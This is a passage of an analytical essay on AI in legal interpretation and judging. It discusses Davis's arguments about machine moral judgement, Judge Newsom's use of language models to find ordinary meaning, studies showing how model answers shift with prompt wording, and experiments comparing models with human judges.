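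Hart points out that the aims behind a ruling need not be moral, since a judge could be serving an efficient or even a wicked policy. Davis doubts that this helps the case for letting machines make such rulings. A machine that cannot choose among good aims may have just as much trouble choosing among evil ones, or among aims that are neither. If so, the limit applies to value judgements generally, although much of his argument is about morality.

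### The first-person perspective

In the 2018 article, Davis assumed that machines could not make moral judgements. In the 2019 article, he also tries to explain why. He argues that moral judgement requires a first-person perspective, the point of view of a conscious subject who evaluates and decides, and that a computer may be unable to have one. He describes this as the beginnings of an argument and does not claim to have proved either step.

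He thinks a point of view is most obviously necessary if moral claims only express preferences, because somebody has to have those preferences. But he thinks it is probably necessary even if some moral claims are objectively true, because on many accounts of morality no scientific instrument could detect their truth. On those accounts, only a subject could recognise that fining the rider is unfair, even if its unfairness is a fact.

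Davis draws on the philosophy of mind to doubt that computers can have a first-person perspective. As far as anyone knows, everything a computer does has a physical explanation. But science has not yet satisfactorily explained consciousness, free will or a unified self, which all seem to belong to the first-person perspective. Free will is probably the easiest of these to connect with judging. Suppose a neuroscientist convinced the magistrate that prior causes fix all her decisions. She would still have to decide the scooter case, and the news would not help her. She would have to deliberate as if the choice were open. Davis takes this as a sign that the scientific picture leaves out something a decision-maker needs, and that a machine confined to what science describes might lack it.

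If the lack of a scientific account of subjective experience were evidence that computers don't have any, it would seem to be evidence that magistrates don't either, since their brains are also physical. Davis acknowledges that many thinkers see nothing special enough about biology to rule out a computer supporting a mind. He also discusses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions so well that his written answers would fool a native speaker. Searle concluded that following such instructions is not the same as understanding Chinese. Davis notes that Searle accepted that computers might one day be conscious and denied only that simulating consciousness is enough to prove it.

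A defender of the argument could still reply that each person knows from her own case that a human brain can support a point of view, while nobody has comparable evidence about a computer. This is a decent reason for caution, but it falls well short of showing that a computer could never have a point of view.

The argument could also be challenged without disputing its claim about consciousness. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman suggested in 2011 that positivists should challenge David Hume's principle that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". If some moral conclusions did follow from facts, a machine might be able to derive them from those facts, whether or not it was conscious. Davis calls this a crucial question for his view and leaves it open.

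### Machine lawyers but not machine judges

Davis later drew the line elsewhere. *Of Robolawyers and Robojudges* (Davis 2022) distinguishes two breakthroughs that AI would need to handle litigation. One is abduction, which he loosely equates with common sense and treats as a form of instrumental reasoning. (Philosophers usually use the word for inferring the best explanation of the evidence.) The other is purposive reasoning, which forms objectives as well as the means to them. He predicts that AI will probably make strides in abduction but not in forming objectives. People might therefore welcome machine lawyers, which could give strategic advice and argue in court, but should not trust machines with judges' similar tasks.

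Lawyers may need less purposive reasoning than judges because their clients do some of it for them. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a client specifies the outcome she wants, such as avoiding responsibility for an injury, and the lawyer translates it into legal claims. The scooter rider's lawyer can likewise start from her wish to avoid the fine. Nobody gives the magistrate such an objective. The park rule gives her some idea of what the council wanted, but in a hard case the council's aim is unclear.

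This is in slight tension with the earlier articles. In 2018 Davis suggested that the limits on machine judges might extend to machine lawyers, because lawyers too must sometimes make moral judgements about what the law is. The two positions are compatible if he welcomes machine lawyers only in litigation. He also argued in 2018 that lawyers in open court may be freer to take aggressive positions because a judge will examine them. Advice that a client acts on without anyone reviewing it has no such safeguard. Even in litigation, American professional rules forbid a lawyer to assist a client in conduct the lawyer knows to be criminal or fraudulent, and a machine lawyer would need the same limits built in.

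The 2022 version has the advantage that it can be tested without settling what consciousness is. It is a prediction about what AI will do, and a system that reliably formed sensible objectives would count against it even if the system had no experiences. It is also more modest, since "will probably not" is a weaker reason for a permanent limit than "cannot". According to a biographical note of March 2022, Davis was then writing a book on AI for Cambridge University Press called *Unnatural Law*. The title recalls a joke in the 2018 article that natural law may be beyond artificial intelligence, which could interpret only "unnatural law".

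### Does a ban follow?

If all four of the 2018 propositions are true, a machine cannot by itself do everything a judge ought to do. This alone does not show that people should keep machines out of judging, because there is no need to prohibit what machines cannot do anyway.

The best reply is that a machine without moral judgement could still produce a ruling that looked as if it came from moral judgement, and a court could still fine the rider based on it. The law forbids unqualified people to perform surgery for much the same reason, since they can cut into a patient even though they can't operate properly.

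That reply works only if the imitation would be worse than the human judges actually available. Davis concedes in a footnote that it is hard to say whether people make better moral judgements than AI would. He says one could even imagine that a machine's random departures from human judgement would be closer to the right answer as often as further from it. He answers that such scepticism would seem to encourage people to give up on moral judgement entirely. But someone can firmly believe that there are right answers and still doubt that an overworked local court finds them more often than a good imitation would. Davis also mentions an objection to machine judges that does not depend on accuracy. The scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that in a democracy, whoever passes judgement should also be liable to face it, which would exclude even some very wise machines.

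A more practical objection is that if, as Davis puts it, AI needs people to choose its ultimate ends, people could choose them and leave the rest to the machine. The council could declare that pedestrians' safety comes before riders' convenience, and the machine could work out what this means for scooters, skateboards and mobility aids.

Davis illustrates how this can go wrong with a self-driving car that has the apparently harmless goal of minimising expected deaths. A drunk driver swerves into its path. One manoeuvre gives the drunk driver a 5 per cent chance of surviving and a child crossing the street a 55 per cent chance, an average of 0.6 survivors. The other gives the driver a 95 per cent chance and the child 5 per cent, an average of 1.0. The car chooses the second and very probably kills the child. Whoever set the goal may never have meant to treat the drunk driver and the child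 alike.

The designers could revise the goal to take account of fault, but later cases would probably raise other problems they had not foreseen. Davis (2019) adds that circumstances and moral values change, and that the people who set the machine's goals make mistakes, which the machine will then repeat. These points are plausible, but they mostly support having people check and correct the machine's goals. They are a weaker reason for having a person decide each case, especially as human judges also inherit mistakes from earlier judges.

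His claim that moral judgements are "local", so that abstract principles rarely settle a particular dispute, would support having a person judge each case. If the council's ranking of safety over convenience left it unclear what to do about a slow scooter in an empty park, somebody would have to make a new judgement, and then another for a fast one at a school gate. How often this happens probably varies a great deal between areas of law. People could supply the ends in advance where it is rare, and where it is common a person could still answer the moral question in each case while the machine did everything else, as in Davis's comparison with juries. But the machine's output would then frame the question. If the magistrate saw only the question of whether safety outweighs convenience, she might never consider that the council had been worried about noise.

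## How machines describe and predict the law, and where values enter

Limiting machines to descriptive interpretation seems to presuppose that describing and predicting the law is purely factual work. If that were true, a machine's power to frame the judge's question would matter less. Forecasting how a court will rule and asking a language model what a word ordinarily means are two kinds of descriptive work that test this assumption.

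### Forecasting the magistrate

Suppose a company wants to forecast whether magistrates will uphold fines like the scooter rider's. It collects past cases, labels each one with its outcome, and trains a model to find patterns connecting the facts with the outcomes. The model then estimates the probability that each new fine will be upheld. At every step, the company has to make choices it can't settle from the facts alone.

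If magistrates have ruled on only a few electric scooters, the company will need to add cases about similar things. Deciding whether a moped is similar enough means deciding whether its noise, speed or size matters, which is close to asking what the ban is for. To choose reliably between collections of cases by comparing their forecasts, the company would need plenty of scooter rulings to test them on, and with that many it would hardly need the moped cases.

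Labelling the cases is a separate problem, because the label determines what the model learns to predict. One magistrate may cancel a fine because a scooter is not a vehicle, and another because a tree hid the sign. A model trained on the label "fine cancelled" learns to predict what will happen to riders, which is enough for a rider who only wants to know her chances. Someone who wants to know what the law requires needs a model trained on labels like "scooter not a vehicle", which learns to predict how magistrates read the rule. To create those labels, somebody first has to read each judgment and decide which reason decided the case.

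The company also has to choose which errors the model should avoid. If magistrates uphold 90 fines out of 100, a program that always forecasts "upheld" is right 90 per cent of the time but useless to the ten riders who would have won. If the company treated a missed win as worse than a missed loss, it would produce a different program. It must also decide whether to include the magistrate's name or the rider's age. Testing can show whether these details improve the forecasts, but not whether a court should rely on forecasts that use them.

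The model might estimate a 70 per cent chance that the magistrate will uphold the fine. This means roughly that magistrates upheld fines in seven out of ten cases that the model treats as similar.

Scholars disagree about how well such systems work. In 2018 Davis quoted a claim by Richard and Daniel Susskind that they already beat expert litigators at predicting the results of patent disputes and US Supreme Court cases. But in a position paper that covers both predictive systems and language models, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan argue that evaluations of AI for consequential legal tasks do not show that it is useful and trustworthy in real settings. They add that the tasks hardest to evaluate tend to be those that would change the profession most.

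The company's choices are mostly judgements about which errors matter and to whom, and none requires a view on whether the rider ought to pay. Forecasts can also be checked, because the magistrate eventually rules and anyone can count how often the forecasts were right over many cases. Interpretations are harder to check because, as Janeček and Sartor point out, there is no precisely defined ground truth for whether a chatbot has read the park rule correctly. Researchers have to compare its answer with precedents or ask people how persuasive they find it.

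### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

In 2024, a US federal appeals court decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, a dispute over whether James Snell's insurance coverage for "landscaping" included an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result) proposing that judges consider using large language models to help find the ordinary meaning of legal words.

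As a textualist, Newsom holds that judges should give legal words the meaning they conveyed to reasonable readers when the text was written. Textualists usually look for that meaning in dictionaries or large databases of real usage. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, list the advantages Newsom saw in language models. Companies train them on everyday language from many sources, including DIY sites and online chatter. The models are sensitive to context, and anyone can use them. He thought they were more transparent than dictionaries, whose makers work in private, and probably harder to manipulate if the judge documents her research. He wanted them to be "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit".

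He also saw risks, which *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) summarises. A model can make things up, and it may underrepresent people who rarely write online. Lawyers might look for a prompt that gives the answer they want, and future litigants might try to corrupt the training data. When Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described the sled but not the knitted hat that the word refers to in parts of the United States.

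Newsom used language models again in *United States v. Deleon*, also in 2024. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the question was whether he should get a longer sentence for having "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom prompted three models several times to define the phrase. They consistently defined it as requiring tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. This matched the dictionaries and his own intuition, and he concluded that Deleon should not have received the longer sentence.

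In both cases he asked what the words meant, not who should win. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* quotes him as saying that judges should not ask ChatGPT "for the answer to the question presented in the case", partly because of the "ick factor". Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals asked a question closer to the facts of his case. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), he used a model to test whether it is common knowledge that a dog will come to harm if left in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat.

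### What goes into an ordinary meaning

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* identifies two assumptions behind Newsom's method: that there is one correct answer, and that a capable model can reliably supply it. Most critics have attacked the second, but whether the first holds depends partly on several choices the person asking makes.

She first has to choose which term to ask about. Newsom asked about the whole phrase "physically restrained", while the dictionary method defines each word separately. By asking about a term's ordinary meaning, she also chooses one kind of legal argument over others. Janeček and Sartor list eleven kinds, including arguments from technical meaning, precedent and purpose. They write the argument from ordinary meaning as a conditional: if including bicycles in "vehicle" fits ordinary language, then "vehicle" should be interpreted as including bicycles. A language model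 could help show that the "if" part is true. The "should" comes from a legal convention that other arguments can defeat. In their example, a park guardian relies on ordinary language to keep out a boy's new bicycle. The guardian loses to an argument from the rule's purpose because Janeček and Sartor assume that purpose is the stronger argument here. Evidence of how people use "vehicle" could not show which argument is stronger.

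The prompt has to include some context, because a word's meaning depends on its setting. Pruss and Allen use *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) to show how much can depend on which context a judge includes. A 1964 law forbids employers to discriminate because of a person's sex. Justice Gorsuch held that this protects gay and transgender employees, because the employer would have accepted the same trait in someone of a different sex. Justice Alito, like Gorsuch an avowed textualist, objected that hardly any American in 1964 would have understood the law that way. A model asked to answer as an American in 1964 would probably give Alito's reading, while one given only the statute's words and asked to reason from them might give Gorsuch's. Pruss and Allen argue that no empirical method can settle which approach is right, and their argument is convincing for a case like this. For a delivery van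 in the park, though, almost any sensible context would give the same answer.

Choosing a model means choosing whose language counts, because companies train models on different texts and then adjust them using ratings from human workers. Pruss and Allen cite the legal scholars Lee and Egbert, who object that too little is known about the texts to tell whether they represent ordinary speech, and that many raters are not native English speakers. Even with full information, someone would have to decide which speakers a model should represent. For an insurance policy, they might be all Americans or only the kind of people who buy that policy.

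Finally, someone has to decide what legal conclusion to draw from the answer. Suppose a model estimates that 45 per cent of people would call installing a trampoline "landscaping". A judge could conclude that the word's ordinary meaning excludes it, or that the word is ambiguous. That choice could decide the case, because American courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy in the customer's favour. The estimate doesn't establish how much disagreement makes a word ambiguous.

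### Do the answers hold steady?

Researchers have tested the more basic assumption that a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Hoffman and Arbel, legal scholars who proposed using language models to interpret contracts, tried 20 machine-made paraphrases of their questions. Choi, another legal scholar, generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of their five scenarios and found that the answers depended considerably on the wording, across various models and training methods. Waldon and colleagues tested only two scenarios but showed that subtle edits to the prompt could easily change a model's answer.

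*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) summarises those results and reports a much larger test, with 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, a driver's policy covers damage to "car accessories", and the driver claims for a GPS device that broke in an accident. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered, "considering just how" ordinary speakers would understand the key term. They put each question in nine forms. Some only reversed "yes or no" or the order of two options, while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was, or was not, covered.

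The models answered all nine forms of the question consistently in only nine of the 2,070 scenario-model combinations. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so they were probably not responding to the scenarios. Changing "do you agree that he is covered?" to "do you agree that he is not covered?" shifted one large model's share of "covered" judgements by more than 40 percentage points.

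GPT-4, the best model, was more consistent than the headline figure suggests. It was unanimous in only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125 of them. Some of the question forms were also deliberately awkward. Asking whether someone disagrees that a person is not covered would confuse many people, and the human participants used for comparison were not asked all nine versions. Still, even without the four forms that most often produced a dissenting answer, the models were unanimous only 33 per cent of the time. A lawyer could exploit this inconsistency by trying different prompts until one gave the answer she wanted.

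The researchers also compared the models with people. In an earlier study, Waldon and colleagues had put the same scenarios to more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States, with an average of about 30 judgements per scenario. GPT-4 did best. Its answers to the plain yes-or-no question explained 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered. With the best cut-off for turning its probabilities into a verdict, it matched the majority 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". But the researchers chose that cut-off using the human answers, which a judge with a new question would not have. The cut-off also counted some scenarios as covered even though GPT-4 leaned slightly towards "not covered".

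Purushothama and colleagues consider an error in one case in six too high for a court. That seems right if the model's answer settles the matter, but less clear if it is one piece of evidence among several. Where people were closely divided, an individual judge would often disagree with the majority too. It would be more useful to compare the model with a judge using a dictionary, but the study tested laypeople.

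One of GPT-4's worst errors shows how the choice of term in a prompt can affect the result. In the scenario, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17 per cent of people did. The prompt had told it to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bath plainly is one. People may have given more weight to the fact that paint isn't water, in which case the choice of term partly caused the model's error.

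All 15 models are old by the standards of 2026, and the researchers chose models with little training beyond the initial stage because judges had argued that the amount of text in that stage made models useful. This makes the study a fair test of Newsom's argument but a poor guide to current systems. Agreement with people also improved with model size. Outside law, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from rigid scoring methods, and that modern models were steadier than researchers had thought. Rigid scoring probably doesn't explain the insurance results, though, because when Purushothama and colleagues read all 1,242 answers from one of the large models, they found only 14 that might not have matched the choices offered.

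In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann and colleagues call the results of the method's supporters brittle and often arbitrary, and also question whether the method measures what it claims to. Newsom valued the models because they had absorbed how people use words, but Purushothama and colleagues worry that a model asked for a definition may mostly imitate what people write about words, in dictionaries and online discussions. Such a model could give perfectly stable answers and still describe ordinary usage poorly.

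### Is ordinary meaning a fact?

Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could match public opinion very closely, it wouldn't have discovered a legal text's ordinary meaning, because ordinary meaning isn't a fact about anyone's actual opinions. Leading textualists themselves describe it as what a hypothetical reader would understand, or what words convey to "reasonable people". Pruss and Allen conclude that applying legal terms is inherently normative, since the interpreter has to judge what is reasonable.

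Pruss and Allen find the same problem in an experiment by Engel and McAdams, who used GPT to study the park rule. An earlier survey had asked 2,800 people whether bicycles, ambulances and other things were vehicles. Engel and McAdams tried different prompts and settled on one that asked GPT to estimate, on a seven-point scale, how many of the people surveyed would call each thing a vehicle. GPT's answers matched the survey fairly well. Pruss and Allen object that this method only reconstructs a result the researchers had already decided was correct.

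However, it is normal to tune an instrument against known results, as long as it then works on new ones. The argument about hypothetical readers is not decisive either. The average family is also hypothetical, but its income is a fact once someone has specified which families to count. Pruss and Allen's argument about the word "reasonable" is stronger. If a reasonable reader is just one who is fluent and attentive, a survey could come close to finding out what she would think. But if she must also be sensible about what a park rule is for, whoever describes her has to decide which purposes are sensible, and a survey can't decide that.

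The best way to defend Newsom's method is to accept most of this. Judges already use dictionaries, and critics have long complained that they shop around for the definition that suits them. Hoffman and Arbel argue that a language model doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, only harder to misuse than the alternatives. A judge could settle on her question before seeing any answers, ask it in several forms, use more than one model and publish everything. That would make shopping for an answer harder than it is with dictionaries. Even Pruss and Allen expect judges to use models as flawed evidence of what "vehicle" means, and insist only that judges should never ask one whether a parent with a pushchair broke the rule. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal, which goes much further than this defence would justify.

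It may be hard to keep evidence about a word's meaning separate from the decision. Once the models in *Deleon* had defined "physically restrained" as requiring tangible force, there was little left to decide about a man who had only pointed a gun. But their definition also matched everything else Newsom had consulted, so it may not have changed his mind. A case in which the models' answers contradicted his view would be a harder test. Waldon and colleagues suggest the more modest use of helping judges brainstorm readings and arguments they might have missed. Models can do this even if their answers vary, because the judge still has to find a reason to accept any of them.

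A similar defence could apply to legal standards. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) investigates whether models can approximate people's judgements about negligence and consent, which courts invoke but rarely measure. If they can, a court could use them to learn what most people think careful driving requires, though it would still have to decide whether most people are right.

### Choosing the likeliest reading

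A system that predicts which reading judges would adopt might assign different probabilities to several readings, as in this invented example for the park rule.

| Reading of "vehicle" | Probability | Slow electric scooter | Fast electric scooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything with a motor | 50% | Banned | Banned |
| Only cars and motorcycles | 30% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Anything moving fast enough to injure someone | 20% | Allowed | Banned |

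A system that adopts the most likely reading would ban both scooters, even though the rider of the slow one has only an even chance of a fine, because the other two readings let her stay. Which reading is most likely also depends on how finely the system divides them. Suppose it split the first reading into "anything with a motor", at 28 per cent, and "anything with a motor except mobility aids", at 22 per cent. "Only cars and motorcycles" would then be the most likely reading, and both riders would go free, although nothing about scooters or judges had changed.

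Forecasting the outcome directly would avoid that problem. The fast rider has a 70 per cent chance of a fine, however anyone divides the readings. But fining her because 70 is more than 50 still treats a wrongful fine as no worse than wrongly letting her off. If a court thought a wrongful fine was three times as bad, it should fine her only if the probability was above 75 per cent, so she would not be fined. The calculation also equates the chance that judges would adopt a reading with the chance that the reading is right. Davis doubts that the two are the same. He suggests that one reason for protecting US federal judges from direct elections may be the view that the popular answer to a legal question is not necessarily the right one.

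A Florida judge made a choice of this sort in 2022, without a language model. She had to decide whether a public health power over "sanitation" allowed the government to require masks on public transport. As Pruss and Allen describe the case, she found two senses of the word, cleaning something and keeping something clean, and thought that only the second would cover masks. She searched a language database and found that the first was more common, which supported her decision to strike down the requirement. Other scholars who did their own textual analysis reached the opposite conclusion. Even if her count was right, the fact that people use one sense more often doesn't show that a statute should be read in that sense.

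Predicting the most likely outcome can also carry over past unfairness. Davis imagines a firm where women do worse by apparently objective measures because colleagues harass them. A program trained on the firm's records would predict, perhaps accurately, that women will do worse, and a firm that used its predictions to hire would penalise women for having been harassed. He thinks a program that predicts rulings could similarly pick up judges' prejudices, and might repeat them more faithfully than a practising lawyer, who might try to interpret the law without those prejudices.

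A machine that predicts from past decisions could widen the disparities in them. Suppose magistrates have upheld 70 per cent of fines against young riders and 40 per cent of fines against older ones, in cases otherwise alike. A machine that always followed the likelier outcome would uphold every fine against young riders and none against older ones, widening the gap from 30 percentage points to 100. If age were removed from the data and the groups were equal in size, the overall rate would be 55 per cent, and the machine would uphold every fine, including those against older riders, whom magistrates usually let off. That would treat the groups equally, but somebody would still have to decide whether the magistrates had been too hard on the young or too soft on the old. A rider's lawyer, however, would want a forecast that included the prejudice, since it affects her client's chances.

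If machines replaced judges, the stock of human rulings would go out of date, as Davis warned. Retraining a machine on its own decisions would also inflate the apparent support for whichever reading it already favoured. Suppose a machine is trained on 100 human rulings, divided 50, 30 and 20 among the three readings, then decides 100 cases and adopts the first reading every time. That reading now accounts for 150 of the 200 rulings, or 75 per cent. After another 100 cases, it accounts for 83 per cent. The machine's forecasts would look increasingly certain, although nobody had found a new reason to prefer that reading. Reserving some cases for human judges would help, but less if those judges could see the machine's forecasts and tended to follow them.

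### A difference of degree

Even work that seems purely descriptive therefore mixes facts and values. A statistician who measures unemployment has to decide whether to count people who have given up looking for work, and her values may influence that decision. But once she has decided, her figure is right or wrong regardless of what anyone would like it to be. Similarly, enough rulings can show that a forecast that magistrates will uphold 70 per cent of certain fines is wrong, though they can't show that the ban ought not to cover scooters. Descriptive claims are still distinct from normative ones, even though descriptive work can also involve value judgements.

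Value judgements matter more for some questions than for others. Reporting whether any court has ruled on scooters involves hardly any, though machines can still get it wrong. Janeček and Sartor cite a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 34 per cent on legal queries. Forecasting a fine involves more, and stating the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" may involve more still, at least for something as doubtful as a scooter. One can test how much these judgements matter by changing the context, model or cut-off and seeing whether the answer changes. A delivery van will probably count as a vehicle under any sensible choice of these, so it hardly matters who makes the choice. If the answer for a scooter depends on whether the prompt mentions pedestrians' safety, whoever wrote the prompt has largely chosen the reading.

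If a model's answer flips because someone wrote "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", the model has a defect that better models may fix. But better models could not resolve a disagreement about whether the views of Americans in 1964 belong in the prompt, because the model does not cause that disagreement. A rule that let machines only describe and predict would leave such choices to the people who build and question the machines. A court could at least require those people to disclose what they chose and how the answer changed when they chose differently.

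## Whether machines can make the value judgements that law requires

The case for reserving normative interpretation for people depends heavily on the claim that machines cannot make value judgements. People who say this may mean that a machine's answers would be worse than a good judge's, or that the answers could be good enough but the machine would not give them for the right reasons. They may also mean that a judge needs experiences or aims of her own, and that a machine has neither. Researchers can learn a lot from experiments about a machine's answers, and something about its reasons, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether it has aims of its own.

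Davis wrote in 2018, with chess and Go programs in mind, that computers had so far dealt only with means and not with ultimate ends. His claim no longer describes what machines produce. A chatbot asked whether the scooter rider deserves her fine will give an answer that weighs her convenience against pedestrians' safety and recommends an outcome. It is less clear whether the recommendation is any good, or whether the model chose the end it serves in any meaningful sense.

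### Principles, cases and predictions

Davis described three ways to build moral judgement into a machine. Programmers could give it general principles, let it learn from particular cases, or have it predict how people would judge.

He illustrates the use of principles with four that the physicist Max Tegmark proposed. Roughly, they are that there should be as much positive experience and as little suffering as possible, that the positive experiences should be varied, that conscious beings should be free to pursue their own goals unless a more important principle forbids it, and that the future should be one that most people today would consider happy. Suppose a court gave a machine this list and asked about the scooter. The rider's freedom counts in her favour and the pedestrians' fear of being hit counts against her, but the list doesn't determine how much each counts in this park at this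 hour. People disagree about the principles, but even if they agreed, the machine would still have to weigh the rider's freedom against the pedestrians' fear.

Language models have changed this route somewhat. A programmer in 2018 would have had to define suffering precisely enough for a computer to measure it, whereas a language model can apply a principle stated in ordinary words to a slow scooter in an empty park. But the model relies on what it absorbed from its training text about how people weigh such things, so this route now depends in large part on learning from cases.

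Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, tells a story about how learning from cases can go wrong. A residents' association buys a robot to guard a park and gives it the rule "No vehicles in the park". The robot snatches a child's toy car. The association limits the rule to motorised vehicles and tells the robot to respond appropriately. When a motorcycle and a motorised wheelchair come in, the robot does nothing, because it cannot work out what would be appropriate. The manufacturer then installs a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of similar rules being enforced in other parks, which law students have labelled as appropriate or not.

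This helps a good deal. The robot now mostly gives spoken reminders, and it recognises a model of motorcycle that it has never seen. But it also turns away a quiet electric motorcycle, although the association made the rule because of noise, and it blocks an ambulance. It bans half of a group of mini-mopeds because it rates them 50.01 per cent likely to be vehicles, and lets in the other half, which it rates at 49.99 per cent.

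Licato's robot is hypothetical, and a current language model would very probably let the ambulance through. More examples of emergencies would have fixed the robot's mistake with the ambulance. But the robot could not have learned from more examples of other parks that this association cared about noise, and the labels recorded which responses the students approved of, not why.

A machine could also learn values by watching what people do. Tegmark suggests that a robot looking after a retired man might infer his values from his activities. Davis objects that the man may be a liar and a thief, in which case the robot would learn to help him lie and steal, even if he believes both are wrong.

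### Moral reasons and other reasons

Court rulings seem better material for teaching a machine than one man's habits, since judges are supposed to be trying to get the answer right. But as Davis warned, moral reasons are only part of what moves judges. Suppose a magistrate cancels a scooter rider's fine. She may think the fine is unfair, want to avoid an appeal, let off all first offenders out of habit, or like this rider because he is well-spoken. The record shows the same cancelled fine in each case. Her written reasons would help only somewhat, because the reasons a judge publishes are not always the ones that moved her.

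*The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a method in which researchers train one model on the past decisions of a single identified judge and another on similar cases from many judges, then give both models the same case. A difference between their answers suggests that the result depends on who is judging, but it doesn't show whether the judge is wrong to differ from her colleagues. A magistrate who is unusually lenient with young riders might be biased towards them, or she might be the only one who has noticed that the fine is a month's spending money for a teenager. The method would also miss a prejudice that every magistrate shared.

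So somebody has to decide which influences on past rulings were legitimate. Even if Davis is right that a machine could not do this alone, people could make some of these decisions for it, by telling it to ignore accents or to disregard a group of rulings they now consider unjust. But they could not list every bad influence in advance, so the machine would still repeat the prejudices nobody had noticed.

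Predicting what people would judge has the same difficulty, along with the circularity and the shrinking stock of human rulings that Davis also raises. Its advantage is that nobody has to settle which moral theory is true. Whether any of these approaches works well enough is partly an empirical question, and since 2025 researchers have put many legal and moral questions to language models and people.

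### Models as judges

The best-known of these experiments is *Judge AI* by Posner and Saran. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model more like the judges, with little success.

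Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee, in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, describes the case they used, in which a driver injures a friend in an accident while giving the friend a lift, and the question is which state's law applies. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. GPT-5 answered correctly every time, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

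A score of 100 per cent requires an answer key, so GPT-5's result is good evidence that it could find the legally correct answer where the researchers thought there was one. It is weaker evidence about value judgement, because sympathy was in the experiment as a distraction and a model could score perfectly by ignoring it. In the war crimes case, too, GPT-4o may simply have followed the law more faithfully than the judges did. Posner and Saran ask whether that made it a better judge or a worse one, and suspect that the answer depends more on jurisprudence than on progress in AI.

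In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, decided cases in which applying a rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular case. Their six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two considerations. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide according to justice. Asking them to give reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would decide, which is Davis's predictive route, but they stayed far more rigid than people.

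This is the best evidence here for something like Davis's position. The models could apparently reason from justice when told to, but the instruction determined whether they served law or justice, and a judge in a hard case must serve both. Another possible explanation is that the models took their instructions literally and would have balanced the two aims if asked. All three models were also at least a year old by autumn 2026. The rigidity may be something companies trained into these models and could train out, so it does not establish that machines cannot balance law and justice.

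### The leanings models already have

Models also give evaluative answers when nobody has told them what to value. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes a 2025 experiment on an old dispute about promises. Suppose a supplier agrees to sell goods to one customer, then gets a much better offer. She breaks the contract, fully compensates the first customer and is still better off. Some legal theorists think she has done nothing wrong, while others think she has broken a promise and that money doesn't put that right.

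Rizner and a colleague collected 158,388 pieces of advice on such cases from five AI systems. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. All five correctly calculated that a breach became profitable at about 2,001 dollars. Rizner suggests that they may have differed in their norms, since they agreed on the arithmetic. He works for a company that sells legal software, so he may have a commercial interest in recommending that lawyers check important advice on several systems, but a gap of 96 percentage points is too large for that interest to matter much.

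The models' leanings were not very stable. Telling Claude Opus 4.1 to act as the client's attorney made it recommend breach 24.4 percentage points more often, while the same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Pro recommend it 21 points less often. Some change is reasonable, since a human lawyer may also give a client different advice than she would give a friend, but it is hard to see why the role should move two advisers in opposite directions.

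Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, looked for leanings across a wider range of questions. They asked 26 models and about 250 people for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the length of a traffic stop or the number of hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone. About 250 other people gave the ideal amount. Each model answered every question 20 times, giving only a number. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers but clustered far more tightly. For example, nearly every model answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Patel and colleagues think the models sometimes treated a standard as if it were a fixed rule.

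Some of the differences favoured the government or companies. The median person thought it reasonable to detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the median model answer was 90 days. People thought a criminal defendant should wait 6 weeks for trial, while the models' answer was 12 weeks. People wanted a car manufacturer to spend 15 per cent of its profits on additional safety features, compared with 5 per cent for the models. Some of these gaps may come from models repeating existing law or practice, which the prompt arguably invited by asking for the "legally reasonable" quantity. A model that does this describes a norm without judging it, so a court that took the answer as a judgement of what is reasonable would be using existing practice to justify existing practice.

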